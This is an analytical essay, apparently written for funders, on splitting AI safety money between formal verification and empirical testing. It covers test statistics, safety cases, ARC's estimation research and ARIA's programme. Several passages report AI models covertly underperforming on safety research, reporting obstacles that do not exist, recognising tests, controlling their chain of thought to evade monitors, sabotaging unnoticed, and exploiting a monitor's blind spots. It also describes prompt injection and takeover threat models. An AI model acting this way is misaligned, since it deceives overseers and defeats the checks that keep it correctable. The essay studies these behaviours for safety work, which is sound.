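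To estimate how hard a gap will be for AI to close, a forecaster has to consider the whole gap, not only the proofs. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, apparently Omohundro, predicted that theorem proving at a human PhD level would "open the floodgates" to safety applications. AI systems have since become very good at proofs, but projects like Keystone concern software, for which people could already write most of the specifications.

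The table scores three gaps for a hypothetical funder with £5 million to spend over three years. Every number is made up.

| Gap | Importance | Tractability | Neglect | Resistance to AI | Dependence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing large specifications | 6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| From specification to implementation, for key infrastructure | 8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 1.2 |
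| From small verified networks to large models | 9 | 0.03 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.1 |

Auditing gets the highest dependence score because people can't be confident in a specification or a world model's assumptions until they can review them. Infrastructure gets a smaller bonus because confirming that a machine runs verified code is useless until such code exists. Large models come last despite their importance, and would need a tractability of about 0.41, instead of 0.03, to match auditing.

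The order of the first two gaps depends on how likely AI is to close the infrastructure gap without help. The table puts that chance at 60%. A funder who thinks AI will finish many individual proofs but fail to complete and maintain whole systems might lower it to 20%. Resistance to AI would then rise from 0.4 to 0.8, doubling the infrastructure score to 2.4 and moving that gap into first place. The two gaps tie when resistance is about 0.59.

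Current evidence doesn't settle whether the true figure is above or below 0.59. Vero's best agent left 16 of 43 projects (37%) incomplete, which favours auditing. But those projects came with specifications and were far smaller than an operating system, so the share for real infrastructure could be much higher. It could also be lower, because the agent had only 90 minutes for each project and models will improve over three years.

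A funder can also get a misleading result by counting the same fact twice. For example, if other teams would use better AI to close a gap, the funder should count this under neglect or under resistance to AI, but not both. An individual researcher should replace the general estimate of tractability with their own chance of success, which could easily reverse the ranking. Someone who has spent ten years designing user interfaces has a better chance with auditing tools than with kernel proofs.

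The score also leaves out what a failed project teaches. Galois planned its WireGuard project to produce either a machine-checked proof or a detailed account of where the tools and AI models fell short. Either result would help a funder estimate how well infrastructure resists AI, and the choice between the top two gaps in this example depends on that estimate.

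## What formal and empirical work can each show

A funder who has chosen a gap must still decide what kind of evidence could close it. A proof covers every case inside its model but gives no information about anything outside it. Tests run on the real system, including parts nobody modelled, but they cover only the cases someone tried.

A formal proof shows that if the listed assumptions hold, the harm can't happen, or its probability stays below a stated limit. From an empirical test, we can infer that the failure rate is probably below some figure in conditions like those of the test.

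### What a clean test record is worth

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If that chance is below 5%, a tester who has seen no failures can rule out p with 95% confidence. The largest p that the tester can't rule out satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about ln(20)/n, or 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is accurate even for short tests. After 100 clean trials, it gives a bound of 3%, and the exact bound is 2.95%.

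Bounding a failure rate at one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. At a minute each, these would take one computer 5.7 years or a hundred computers three weeks, so software testers can often run them. Engineers at a treatment plant would need 3,000 plant-years without a flood to show that the yearly chance of one is below 1 in 1,000, which is impractical. A single failure in n trials raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

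OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable released model, describes a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks for its coding agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A test of that size is very useful for comparing two models, and a proof about either one would not provide that comparison. But even with no flags in 54,000 tasks, the test would have supported an upper bound of only 1 in 18,000 on the flag rate.

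The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use. If nobody tests the plant during a storm, it could pass a million trials and there could still be a flood in every storm. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a similar warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Tests that a system can recognise

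Unlike a valve, an AI system may recognise a test and behave differently. Suppose a model recognises 40% of its tests and behaves perfectly in those. If the other tests are a fair sample of real use, n trials count as only 0.6n, and the bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 5/n, which would be tolerable. But if the model recognises 99.9% of its tests, three million trials count as only 3,000, and the bound rises from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000.

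The real situation could be worse, because the tests the model doesn't recognise as tests may not be a fair sample. A staged opportunity to do serious harm probably looks more artificial than a request to tidy a spreadsheet, so the model may recognise the tests that matter most.

Models' awareness of being tested appears to be rising. According to a summary quoted in the thezvi newsletter's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that Astra's successor, released in November 2026, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than Astra had. The newsletter's writer infers that similar scores on alignment tests may hide a decline in alignment, since the tests are becoming more misleading. That worry is reasonable, but signs of awareness don't establish that the awareness changed a model's behavior. Counts based on what a model writes can also miss awareness it never mentions.

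One way to catch a model that behaves well only in tests is to read its chain of thought, the text a reasoning model produces while working through a problem. In March 2026 the evidence for this method was reassuring. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes tests in which researchers told models to restrict their reasoning in arbitrary ways, such as by avoiding the word "chromosome" while working on a genetics question. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded in only 0.3% of cases when its reasoning ran to 10,000 characters, and most other models stayed below 10%. Models that can't follow an open instruction about their reasoning are unlikely to be good at disguising it.

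By September, however, OpenAI had announced that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, because it had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. The news site Forkast puts that control at 60.9% for Astra and 16.1% for Sol. These figures are directly comparable with the 0.3% from March only if the reasoning was equally long. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection and sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed.

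Those results show what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. In OpenAI's ordinary alignment tests, Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol, and OpenAI saw no evidence of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. But the argument that a system is safe because monitors would catch misbehaviour is a claim about what the model can do. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its reasoning.

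The rule of three still works for failures that a model wouldn't or couldn't hide. For example, a rounding error that makes a controller misread a sensor will do so whether or not the controller is being tested.

### The case for experiments

Hatfield-Dodds says he likes formal verification, and he favours a portfolio of approaches because the field is so new, but he thinks many papers claim too much. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he rejects three ways people hope formal verification will make AI safe.

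The first route is to prove things about a model's weights, which he considers far too numerous for existing tools. The second is to prove safety relative to a world model, which he says only moves the difficulty. His example is Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal that a DNA synthesiser should run only with a proof that its product is safe for people. He thinks such a proof would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since biologists don't know what much of human RNA does, and that it would also need quantum chemistry.

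The third route is to have AI write formally verified tools and software. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports this, but not as a substitute for making general AI systems safe. He expects explicit software to perform worse than machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so companies will keep using learned systems and somebody will have to deal with the remaining risk. He also thinks limiting AI to tools is unstable, because a user can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action to take next and having a robot carry out the answer.

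His third objection matters most to a funder because it applies even if proofs become free. A proof that every answer from a tool is correct doesn't cover what happens when someone carries out a thousand of those answers in a row. This objection doesn't count against using verified software to contain a learned system, which many advocates now propose. The second objection applies partly to experiments too, since whoever designs a test also has to guess which situations matter. But in an experiment, a real system can fail in a way the designer never imagined, and the designer then learns something.

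OpenAI researchers noticed that, on safety research tasks, Astra abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist, as thezvi recounts in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. They then built pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their stated purpose. Astra completed about 16% of the hidden requirements when the task looked like capabilities work, and about 10% when it looked like safety research. Marcus Williams, who worked on the study, said they had no evidence of a strategy. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model treated the tasks as suspicious but avoided refusing openly. Few people would have thought to write a specification that ruled out this behaviour, so a proof would probably not have covered it.

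Experiments also produce methods that work before anyone can explain why. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker that keeps searching for new prompt injections. In its internal tests, the share of queries in which the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which cut the failure rate by a factor of about 18. Separate tests measured whether people could talk Astra into giving harmful help. Half the prompts in those tests came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, to check whether the gains carried over to unfamiliar attacks.

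No theorem led to that result, and few formal projects have reduced a measured risk in a deployed AI model by so much. But a low average success rate is weak protection against a persistent attacker. If each attempt independently has a 0.21% chance of success, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

### The case for theory

Tegmark and Omohundro distinguish a world that turns out to be safe from one that people are extremely confident is safe. Someone has to justify that confidence before anything goes wrong, and a record without failures is poor justification if the system can recognise tests. A proof has an advantage here because people can check it without trusting the AI system that wrote it.

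The same advantage applies to research by AI agents. An agent trying to sabotage an experiment could choose a slightly wrong comparison, and a busy researcher might never notice. The agent could not get a false theorem past a sound checker. But the checker offers no protection if an agent gives up on a provable theorem and reports that it is too hard, because there is no proof to check. Astra did something close to this with its imaginary obstacles.

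Tegmark and Omohundro would require proofs of safety at many points in society. In their example, a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. The design software, the chips that run it, the factories that sell the chips, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would not operate without a proof of safety, so the group would have to defeat every check. Some of these checks have clear specifications, such as that a chip runs only certified programs. Others depend on a definition of what is safe for humans, and Hatfield-Dodds's objection is strong against those.

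The claim that malicious AI systems will very likely find a weakness if no proof of safety exists goes too far. A respondent to *Why theorems a brief defence*, a post arguing for mathematical guarantees, offers Goldbach's conjecture as a counterexample. The conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is unproven, but the respondent would be comfortable switching on an AI system that was safe if and only if it was true. Mathematicians have good reasons to believe it, including heuristic arguments about how common primes are. High confidence without proof is therefore possible, at least for questions as well-defined as that one. Another point in the replies is that a theorem can be valuable even if its assumptions don't quite match the world.

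A different argument for theory is that empirical methods may all fail together. *Returning to ARC* makes this case at length. Its writer, apparently Paul Christiano, has come back to run the Alignment Research Center (ARC). He guesses that there is a 20% to 30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. By this he means that nobody could get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. He sorts most current research into three groups:

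- work on how training shapes a model's behaviour in new situations
- monitoring and control, so that an attempt to take over would fail
- better detection of misalignment

*Returning to ARC* gives reasons to expect failures within each group to be correlated. If very capable models end up pursuing whatever is rewarded in training, no matter how researchers set up the training, every project in the first group fails at once. Control fails when people can't recognise a harmful action even after someone points it out. Detection reveals the problem, but developers may have no good response.

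Suppose there is a 25% chance that the existing methods all fail together. Adding a method that would fail in the same circumstances leaves that chance at 25%, while adding an unrelated method with a 10% chance of working lowers it to 22.5%. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time, but he thinks its work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover only from, say, 20% to 19.6%.

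Christiano sees problems with waiting until existing methods fail and then developing new ones with help from AI. He expects that period to be chaotic and to last months or years, with immediate threats taking up most people's attention. He also doubts that the failures would teach researchers much, because a model that tries to seize power would do on a larger scale what current models already do when they cheat on a task.

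Christiano gives the best argument against his own project himself: developers could push existing methods much harder than they do. In the other 70% to 80% of cases, those methods could work in principle, but a takeover could still happen because somebody applied them badly. One commenter disputed his starting point, saying most of what companies call alignment is ordinary reinforcement learning and none of the three groups has produced a mature technique. If that is right, the existing methods are more likely to fail together than Christiano thinks, which strengthens the case for both an unrelated method and better experiments.

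### ARC's contest with sampling

ARC tries to estimate how often a network will produce a bad output by calculating from the weights, without running the network. Its goal is a number rather than a proof. Sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results, estimates the same frequency, so researchers can compare the errors of the two methods for the same amount of computing.

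For example, suppose an artificial neuron passes on positive inputs unchanged and outputs zero for negative ones. If its inputs follow a standard normal distribution, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 100 random inputs will typically be off by about 0.06, while the formula gives the exact answer without sampling.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends this to networks with several layers and random weights. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates the averages and correlations of the neurons in the first layer, along with higher-order quantities, called cumulants, that describe how far the values depart from a bell curve. It then uses the results for each layer to calculate those for the next, up to the output. Tracking more cumulants reduces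 the error but requires more computing.

Let n be the number of neurons in each layer and ε the acceptable error. Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs of about n² operations each, for a total of n²/ε². Wu and colleagues' best algorithm needs about n/ε² operations, which makes it n times as fast for large n. They proved this for small ε and networks with a fixed number of layers and simple polynomial neurons. The theorem concerns the average over random weights, so it doesn't guarantee a good estimate for any particular network.

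Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* also tests the method on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, or about 330,000 weights. The method beat sampling across computing budgets that differed by a factor of ten million, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the operations. But it often took longer to run because, according to the paper, nobody had seriously optimised the code for real hardware.

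The gains were largest for rare events, which matter most for safety. Sampling N runs gives almost no information about probabilities far below 1/N, as the rule of three implies. With about the same computing, the new method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. For an event with a probability of one in 100 million, that would take computing equivalent to a million runs, while sampling would need about a billion runs to be as accurate.

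Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* explains how knowledge of a network's structure could produce much larger savings. Suppose a program labels an output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds one time in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is the product of the three probabilities, 10^−18. Estimating that chance directly would take about 10^18 runs, but a hundred million runs for each condition would measure each probability to within about 10%. If the three conditions always occur together, however, the true chance is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate that assumes independence.

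The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls its estimates mechanistic, a term it hasn't formally defined. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. Suppose a network returns 1 on all of the hundred inputs that someone tries. Sampling would put the network's average output at 1. A mechanistic estimate that started at 0 would barely move, because those hundred inputs are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. It would rise to 1 only if there were an explanation of why the network always returns 1. This approach is very cautious, but a network that behaves well only when it recognises a test couldn't exploit it.

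These estimates are still weaker than proofs because they rely on assumptions, such as independence, about whatever nobody has examined, and those assumptions can be false. In response, ARC proposed a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. ARC conjectures, roughly, that for any type of network, some mechanistic method does at least as well as sampling with the same amount of compute, given a short explanation of the network's structure. In an early version, the explanation could simply contain the answer. ARC closed this loophole by requiring the method to answer many randomly chosen questions about the network.

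So far the comparison has a clear winner only on random networks, which have no practical use. Training creates particular patterns that the current method would miss. ARC compares its result to the first step of a proof by induction and expects the next step, following a network through training, to be much harder. *Low probability estimation* reports that in the team's earlier work on small trained transformers, methods that used the network's internals did beat simple sampling. Full understanding is much further off. 4o4-ai's *AlgZoo uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters* reports that the largest trained model ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

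ARC plans to record a network's structure as training creates it, partly because finding it afterwards may be impossible. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient observer learns more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, nobody could calculate its rare behaviour by inspecting them. ARC hopes that explaining the network's structure will take no more computing than training, so the total would at most double.

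The programme also lacks a mathematical definition of the good behaviour it needs to measure. *A Mike's-Eye View* lists this definition among the ingredients ARC needs and has spent very little time on, so success would not advance the search for a general specification. But the contest between mechanistic methods and sampling is unusually easy for outsiders to follow. If a mechanistic method beats sampling on a trained network with a million parameters, a forecaster should raise their estimate of the chance of success considerably. Christiano says that if ARC's bet fails, there is a good chance the team will know within 6 to 12 months.

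### Combining the two in a safety case

ARC accepts some sampling. Nobody can calculate from first principles how often people ask a chatbot for homework help, so somebody has to measure it. *A Mike's-Eye View* justifies this by noting that training may have shaped a model to fool people, whereas nature has not been optimised to fool them. The same reasoning is a good guide to dividing the work in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case breaks one main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each.

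For the treatment plant, the main claim could be that the yearly chance of an overflow is below 1 in 1,000. A simple verified backup opens the valve when the water level rises above 80 centimetres, whatever the AI controller does.

| Smaller claim | Who can support it |
|---|---|
| If inflow, sensor and valve stay within stated limits, the tank never overflows | Verification engineers, with a proof |
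| The code on the chip follows the rule in the proof | Verification engineers, with a proof and a check of the installed program |
| Inflow never adds more than 20 centimetres in one step | Plant engineers, with records or a physical limit |
| The sensor never reads too low by more than its stated margin | Technicians, with calibration tests |
| The valve opens on command | Technicians, with repeated trials |

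If the first two claims are correct, an overflow can happen only when one of the other three fails. Therefore

P(overflow) ≤ P(too much inflow) + P(sensor error) + P(valve failure)

This holds even if the failures are related, for example because a storm also damages the sensor.

The rule of three shows where this case is weak. Twenty years of records without excessive inflow only bound its yearly probability at 15%, which is 150 times too high. Collecting enough records would take far too long, but the engineers could fit an inlet pipe too narrow to deliver more than 20 centimetres in a step and test it at full pressure. For the valve, 30,000 trials without a failure bound the probability of failure at 1 in 10,000 per opening. If the valve has to open 1,000 times a year, the yearly bound is about 10%. A second valve of the same quality would reduce it to about 1 in 100,000, provided that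 the two fail independently. They won't if they share a power supply, so the case also needs evidence of independence.

With three separate 95% bounds, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 15%. To be 95% confident in all three, the engineers should use 4.1/n for each instead of 3/n.

The AI controller's own failure rate doesn't appear in the sum because the verified backup limits what the controller can do. Nobody has to check whether the controller recognises tests and behaves differently during them. The remaining measurements are of pipes, sensors and valves, which can't recognise a test. The controller could still wear out the valve by opening and shutting it every few seconds, so the backup should also limit how often the controller may use it.

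An AI agent that writes code or runs a business has no such backup, so its safety case has to rely much more on monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that OpenAI plans to require a monitoring safety case for every category of workload. Formal work could support one step of such a case by proving that the software cannot start an agent without a monitor attached. Empirical work is needed to find out how often the agent attempts harmful actions and whether the monitor recognises them.

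Suppose tests suggest that an agent attempts serious harm in at most 1 in 10,000 tasks, and that the monitor misses 5% of attempts. Multiplying the two rates gives at most 1 undetected attempt in 200,000 tasks, but this is valid only if the agent's attempts are unrelated to the monitor's blind spots. An agent that could predict those blind spots might attempt harm only when the monitor would miss it, and the rate of undetected attempts could then be as high as 1 in 10,000.

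A more careful author would measure the miss rate with an agent instructed to evade the monitor, as OpenAI did with Astra. If that agent evaded the monitor 40% of the time, the case would support a figure of 1 in 25,000. Even this could be too optimistic, because a model that can underperform without being detected might also hide how well it can evade the monitor.

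## How to divide effort and when to change the split

The treatment plant's safety case needs both proofs and measurements. To divide money across the whole field, a funder has to know which of the two is underfunded, and that depends on what others already pay for.

### Who pays for what now

In 2025 about 620 people worked full time at 68 organisations that do technical AI safety research, according to a count based on their websites. Thirteen of these people, or 2%, worked at the five groups that the count lists under theory, agent foundations or provable safety. Another six groups mix a lot of mathematics with experiments, and including them raises the share to 9%.

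The count lists ARIA as one person, but ARIA's *Funded projects* names at least 18 teams it has funded to work on theory. If each has two full-time researchers, the share rises again to 14%. The count also misses empirical researchers. It lists only 15 people at OpenAI and 50 technical staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, while *The Alignment Project* gives a figure of over 100 for AISI. A reasonable guess is that formal work employs between 2% and 15% of the field.

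The division of money looks very different. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million for mid-2024 to the end of 2027, nearly all of it for formal work. AISI's Alignment Project, backed by several governments, companies and charities, has awarded about £27 million. If these were the only two funds, and the Alignment Project paid only for experiments, formal work would get 69% of the money. That figure excludes AI companies' spending on testing their own models, which is probably much more than both funds combined.

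The Alignment Project's grants are also hard to classify as formal or empirical, because AISI set its priorities by problem, such as stopping AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they try to, rather than by method. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes three of the grants. Economists at Yale and MIT are building a theory of the rules and incentives around AI systems, which is formal work. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is developing an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them in ordinary language, which is mostly empirical. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli's project at Stanford could count as either, because they are working on a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution and will test it at a meaningful scale. Funders would get better figures if they asked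 every applicant to show how their budget divides between theory and experiments.

Smaller sums go to both formal and empirical work. A London start-up raised $2.2 million for an AI tool that searches for proofs that software obeys its safety rules (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*). Founders Pledge, which directs charitable donations, made five grants in the first half of 2026, partly to help regulators test frontier models.

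### A simple rule for the split

Suppose the value of each programme grows with the logarithm of its funding, so that every doubling adds the same amount. If F is the money for formal work and E the money for empirical work, the total value is

w_F ln F + w_E ln E

The weights w_F and w_E reflect how much a doubling of each programme is worth. An extra pound adds w_F/F if it goes to formal work and w_E/E if it goes to empirical work. If one of these were larger, the funder could do better by moving money there. At the best split they are equal, which means that

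formal share = w_F / (w_F + w_E)

With weights of 1 and 3, formal work gets 25% and empirical work 75%.

A forecaster can estimate the weights by comparing what doubling each kind of work would achieve. In the central forecast, each doubling of formal effort had about a 10% chance of finding a general specification, if one exists. Multiplying by a 50% chance that one exists and a 40% chance that it is adopted gives 2%. If doubling empirical work had a 6% chance of preventing the same harm, the weights would be 1 for formal work and 3 for empirical work. The 2% and 6% are guesses, but the table shows that moderate errors cause only small losses. Each loss is expressed as the cut to a well-divided budget that would do the same damage.

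| Formal share, when 25% is best | Loss |
|---|---|
| 2% | 35% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 15% | 3% |
| 35% | 2% |
| 50% | 12% |

The rule applies to the whole field's money rather than to one funder's grants. Suppose others spend £10 million on formal work and £90 million on empirical work, and a funder has another £10 million. The best split of the £110 million is £27.5 million for formal work and £82.5 million for empirical work, so the funder's £10 million should all go to formal work. If others spent £30 million on formal work and £70 million on empirical work, the funder's £10 million should all go to empirical work. A small funder should therefore usually support only one side, and has more to gain from finding out what others spend than from refining the weights.

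### Minimum sizes and complements

The logarithm describes small formal programmes badly, because halving a team can leave it unable to finish a proof at all. Suppose a funder with £10 million is the only one in the field and spends E million pounds on empirical work and F million on formal work. Empirical work is worth 3 ln E, and formal work is worth ln F above some minimum budget and nothing below it. If the minimum is under £2.5 million, the usual split, which gives formal work a quarter of the budget, still works. If the minimum is between £2.5 million and about £3.2 million, the funder should spend exactly the minimum on formal work. If it is higher, the funder should spend everything on empirical work. With £20 million, however, the usual split gives formal work £5 million, which would be enough even if the minimum were £4.5 million.

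Having one team build a verified component and another attack it costs roughly £4.5–6.5 million. In the May 2026 call for cybersecurity projects, Ammann offered about £2.5–3.5 million to each proving team and £2–3 million to a single attacking team. Most of a proving team's money would pay for two to four people and their computing. Theory can be much cheaper, since the Alignment Project's grants started at £50,000. A funder with £1 million can still support formal work, but should fund a theorist rather than a verified operating system, or share the cost of the system with other funders.

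ARIA pays for attackers because they may find what a specification left out, so proofs and tests complement each other. Suppose each pound spent on proofs is useful only with three pounds of testing, so the value is the smaller of proof spending (F) and a third of test spending (E/3). With £10 million, the best split is again 25% for proofs and 75% for tests. But moving £1 million from tests to proofs is as bad as losing 13% of the budget, compared with 2% under the logarithmic rule. A funder who thinks the two kinds of work are strong complements should check that someone is paying for the tests before paying for more proofs.

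### What to start now and what to leave

Some work has to happen in sequence. Suppose the treatment plant's owner needs three years of storm records, a year to build the model, a month for AI to find the proof and a year for the regulator to review it. That takes five years and a month in total, so the reviewed proof will be ready a month after the AI controller's first day. Each month of delay in installing the sensors adds a month to the total. The owner could wait until the fourth year to buy the proof software without losing any time.

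ARIA's original timetable had a similar chain. Under its June 2025 call for proposals, the theorists were due to deliver a full definition of the modelling language in September 2026. The software teams would finish the tools in August or September 2027, and the application teams would deliver products or pilots by the end of that year. If the theory had been four months late and the software had taken as long as planned, the application teams would have had almost no time with the finished tools. They could have started with drafts, but might then have had to redo some of the work.

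Work that AI will soon do cheaply can wait if nothing else depends on it. Suppose a proof costs £1 million today, the cost halves every year, and having the proof is worth £300,000 a year. Waiting a year saves £500,000, so the funder should wait. Waiting a second year would save only £250,000, so the funder should buy the proof after one year. If another team can't start without the proof, having it is worth more, and the funder may need to buy it now.

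Training skilled researchers takes longer than producing proofs. The number of people in technical AI safety has grown by about 21% a year, a rate that doubles it in just over three and a half years. At that rate, a funder who wants twice as many formal researchers by the middle of 2030 has to start now.

A new funder can find researchers faster by reading applications that other funders have turned down. AISI received more than 800 applications for the Alignment Project, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The other 41 teams had already worked with AISI's staff to improve their plans and budgets. AISI first said the next round would open that summer, but later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. Some of the 41 proposals were probably weak, but a new funder could read them in weeks, whereas training a researcher takes years.

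### Leaving theory to AI researchers

A funder could also save its theory budget and spend it on AI labour later. Suppose 50 theorists cost £10 million a year, and that by 2030 AI systems will be able to do a year of the same work for £10,000. £10 million would then buy 50,000 person-years of work instead of 50. If the field has done 500 person-years so far, hiring the theorists now adds about 0.14 doublings, while waiting adds 6.7. On the logarithmic rule, waiting is worth nearly 50 times as much.

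The obvious objection is that people would struggle to check the results. Much of the missing theory consists of definitions, and a proof assistant can't check whether a definition is sound. Cheap AI labour makes this problem worse by producing more candidates. Suppose AI systems propose 1,000 definitions, of which ten are sound. If reviewers accept 90% of the sound ones and 5% of the others, they will accept nine sound definitions and about 50 bad ones, so only 15% of the accepted definitions will be sound. If they accepted only 0.5% of the bad ones, that share would rise to 65%.

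People who have worked on such definitions will probably be better at judging them. Some theory is therefore worth funding now, even if AI soon overtakes it, because it trains reviewers. Work on auditing tools is also worth funding now for the same reason.

Deferral also requires AI systems that can do good theory and will do it honestly. When GPT-6 Astra identified its task as safety research, it completed fewer of the hidden requirements than on similar capabilities work. Ammann says how much AI can help depends on how aligned and reliable it is, and lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030". If they don't, the money saved by deferring will fund research that nobody can trust. And if the first AI systems that can do this research arrive only months before dangerous ones, there may be too little time to use their results.

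The argument for waiting also applies to experiments, since AI systems can write code and run tests. But an experiment on a current model can make that model safer this year, whereas a theorem about future systems usually can't. The case for waiting is therefore stronger for routine proofs and long derivations than for definitions, specifications or tests of systems already in use.

### ARIA's change of plan

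ARIA has already acted on the expectation that AI would do some of its work. The original plan for its Safeguarded AI programme was to contain frontier AI in a secure facility and use it to make narrower AI products with mathematical guarantees. The first of three strands would build tools for writing models and specifications and checking proofs, and the second would train AI to use them. The third would apply the results to areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA's *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* says the third strand aimed to improve on the performance and reliability of current operations.

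For the machine-learning strand, ARIA planned to give £18 million to one British non-profit. It excluded companies and universities as direct hosts because it didn't expect them to meet its standards for governance and security. Applicants needed at least £3.6 million in promised funding from elsewhere. They could use up to 40 pages to describe the organisation and up to ten to answer the technical questions, which included predicting how their results would improve over two years, allowing for general progress in AI.

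That question also applied to the whole strand. In an interview that ARIA published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple recalled telling colleagues shortly before applications closed that he would probably choose none of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and the chief executive agreed. Dalrymple expected general AI models to make much of the strand's work unnecessary.

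ARIA moved the money to the tools and widened their purpose beyond controlling physical systems to include uses such as verifying software and hardware. Dalrymple hoped that AI companies would use the tools to train their own models, because a proof checker's feedback is harder to cheat than ordinary tests. Companies would then do, for their own reasons, much of the work ARIA had planned to fund.

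In 2026 ARIA also changed the applications strand. It dropped the planned second round of projects on physical systems, let the existing ones finish and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA, the speed of AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make dangerous dual-use AI openly available. That, along with Ammann's and Dalrymple's doubts that an international agreement would come in time, weakened the case for showing the world a safer alternative to general-purpose chatbots.

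Cybersecurity offered faster feedback and a more urgent need. Ammann's call puts the value of a robust defence against attacks on code at no less than a trillion pounds a year. That figure assumes the defence stops all such attacks everywhere, so it is of little use for predicting what £20 million will achieve.

Dalrymple handed the programme to Ammann after almost three years and became its technical adviser. Programme directors typically serve for three years, with a possible extension of two (ARIA, *Term-limited by design*, 2026), so the handover is not a sign of failure. ARIA's change of chief executive makes the turn to cybersecurity harder to interpret. Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS at DARPA, took over in February 2026. Dalrymple had already named a verified firewall as his leading idea for a demonstration in November, but ARIA had chosen Fisher by then. Outsiders can't tell how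 much of the turn to cybersecurity came from AI progress and how much from Fisher's experience.

By late 2026 ARIA had its eight cybersecurity projects and was accepting further proposals from proving teams. It reviews these proposals every quarter and may decide to fund none of them. ARIA also listed at least 18 theory projects, with 11 marked as active and seven as closed. The closed projects include Kosoy's on learning theory, and ARIA doesn't say there whether they succeeded.

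The decision to cancel the machine-learning strand looks right so far, at least for proofs about software. Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) describes how a team that develops Lean used general-purpose AI to translate zlib, a compression library found on almost every computer. The team proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. The AI had no special training in theorem proving, and neither did the off-the-shelf model that later solved nearly all the problems in several Lean benchmarks. A new organisation funded in January 2026 would have struggled to stay ahead of these models. The cancelled strand might have helped with building reliable models of a power grid, and there is no similar evidence that general-purpose AI can do that.

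ARIA's experience is weak evidence about how to divide money between formal and empirical work, because the £18 million stayed within a formal programme. It is better evidence about what to fund within such a programme when AI improves quickly. Noticing late cost ARIA money, since it had already funded up to five teams to spend three and a half months each on full proposals. For the cybersecurity call, it asked proving teams for at most five pages and planned to choose new targets every eight weeks. Whether the new plan is better will depend on whether anyone adopts the verified software, and the projects aren't due to finish until November 2027.

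### Reviewing the split

Funders should write down what would change their minds before they see the results. The table lists some reasons to change the formal share.

| Result | Formal share | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers repeatedly fail to break verified software, and operators install it | Up | Proofs are preventing harm in practice |
| Attackers often succeed through something the specification left out | Down | Tests and measurements are the scarcer resource |
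| Models recognise more of their tests or become better at evading monitors | Up | A clean test record is worth less |
| A training method greatly reduces failures under unfamiliar attacks | Down | Empirical work is buying more safety |
| ARC's methods beat sampling on a large trained network | Up | Theory can measure risks that tests miss |
| Governments or companies start paying for verified infrastructure | Down | Other people's money is filling the gap |
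| A large formal programme ends without a successor | Up | The field's total spending on formal work has fallen |
| Powerful AI seems likely before formal results could be ready | Down | A late guarantee is worth little |

The table omits better theorem proving because such progress makes formal work more productive but makes grants for writing proofs less useful. The safest response is to change what formal funding pays for, as ARIA did.

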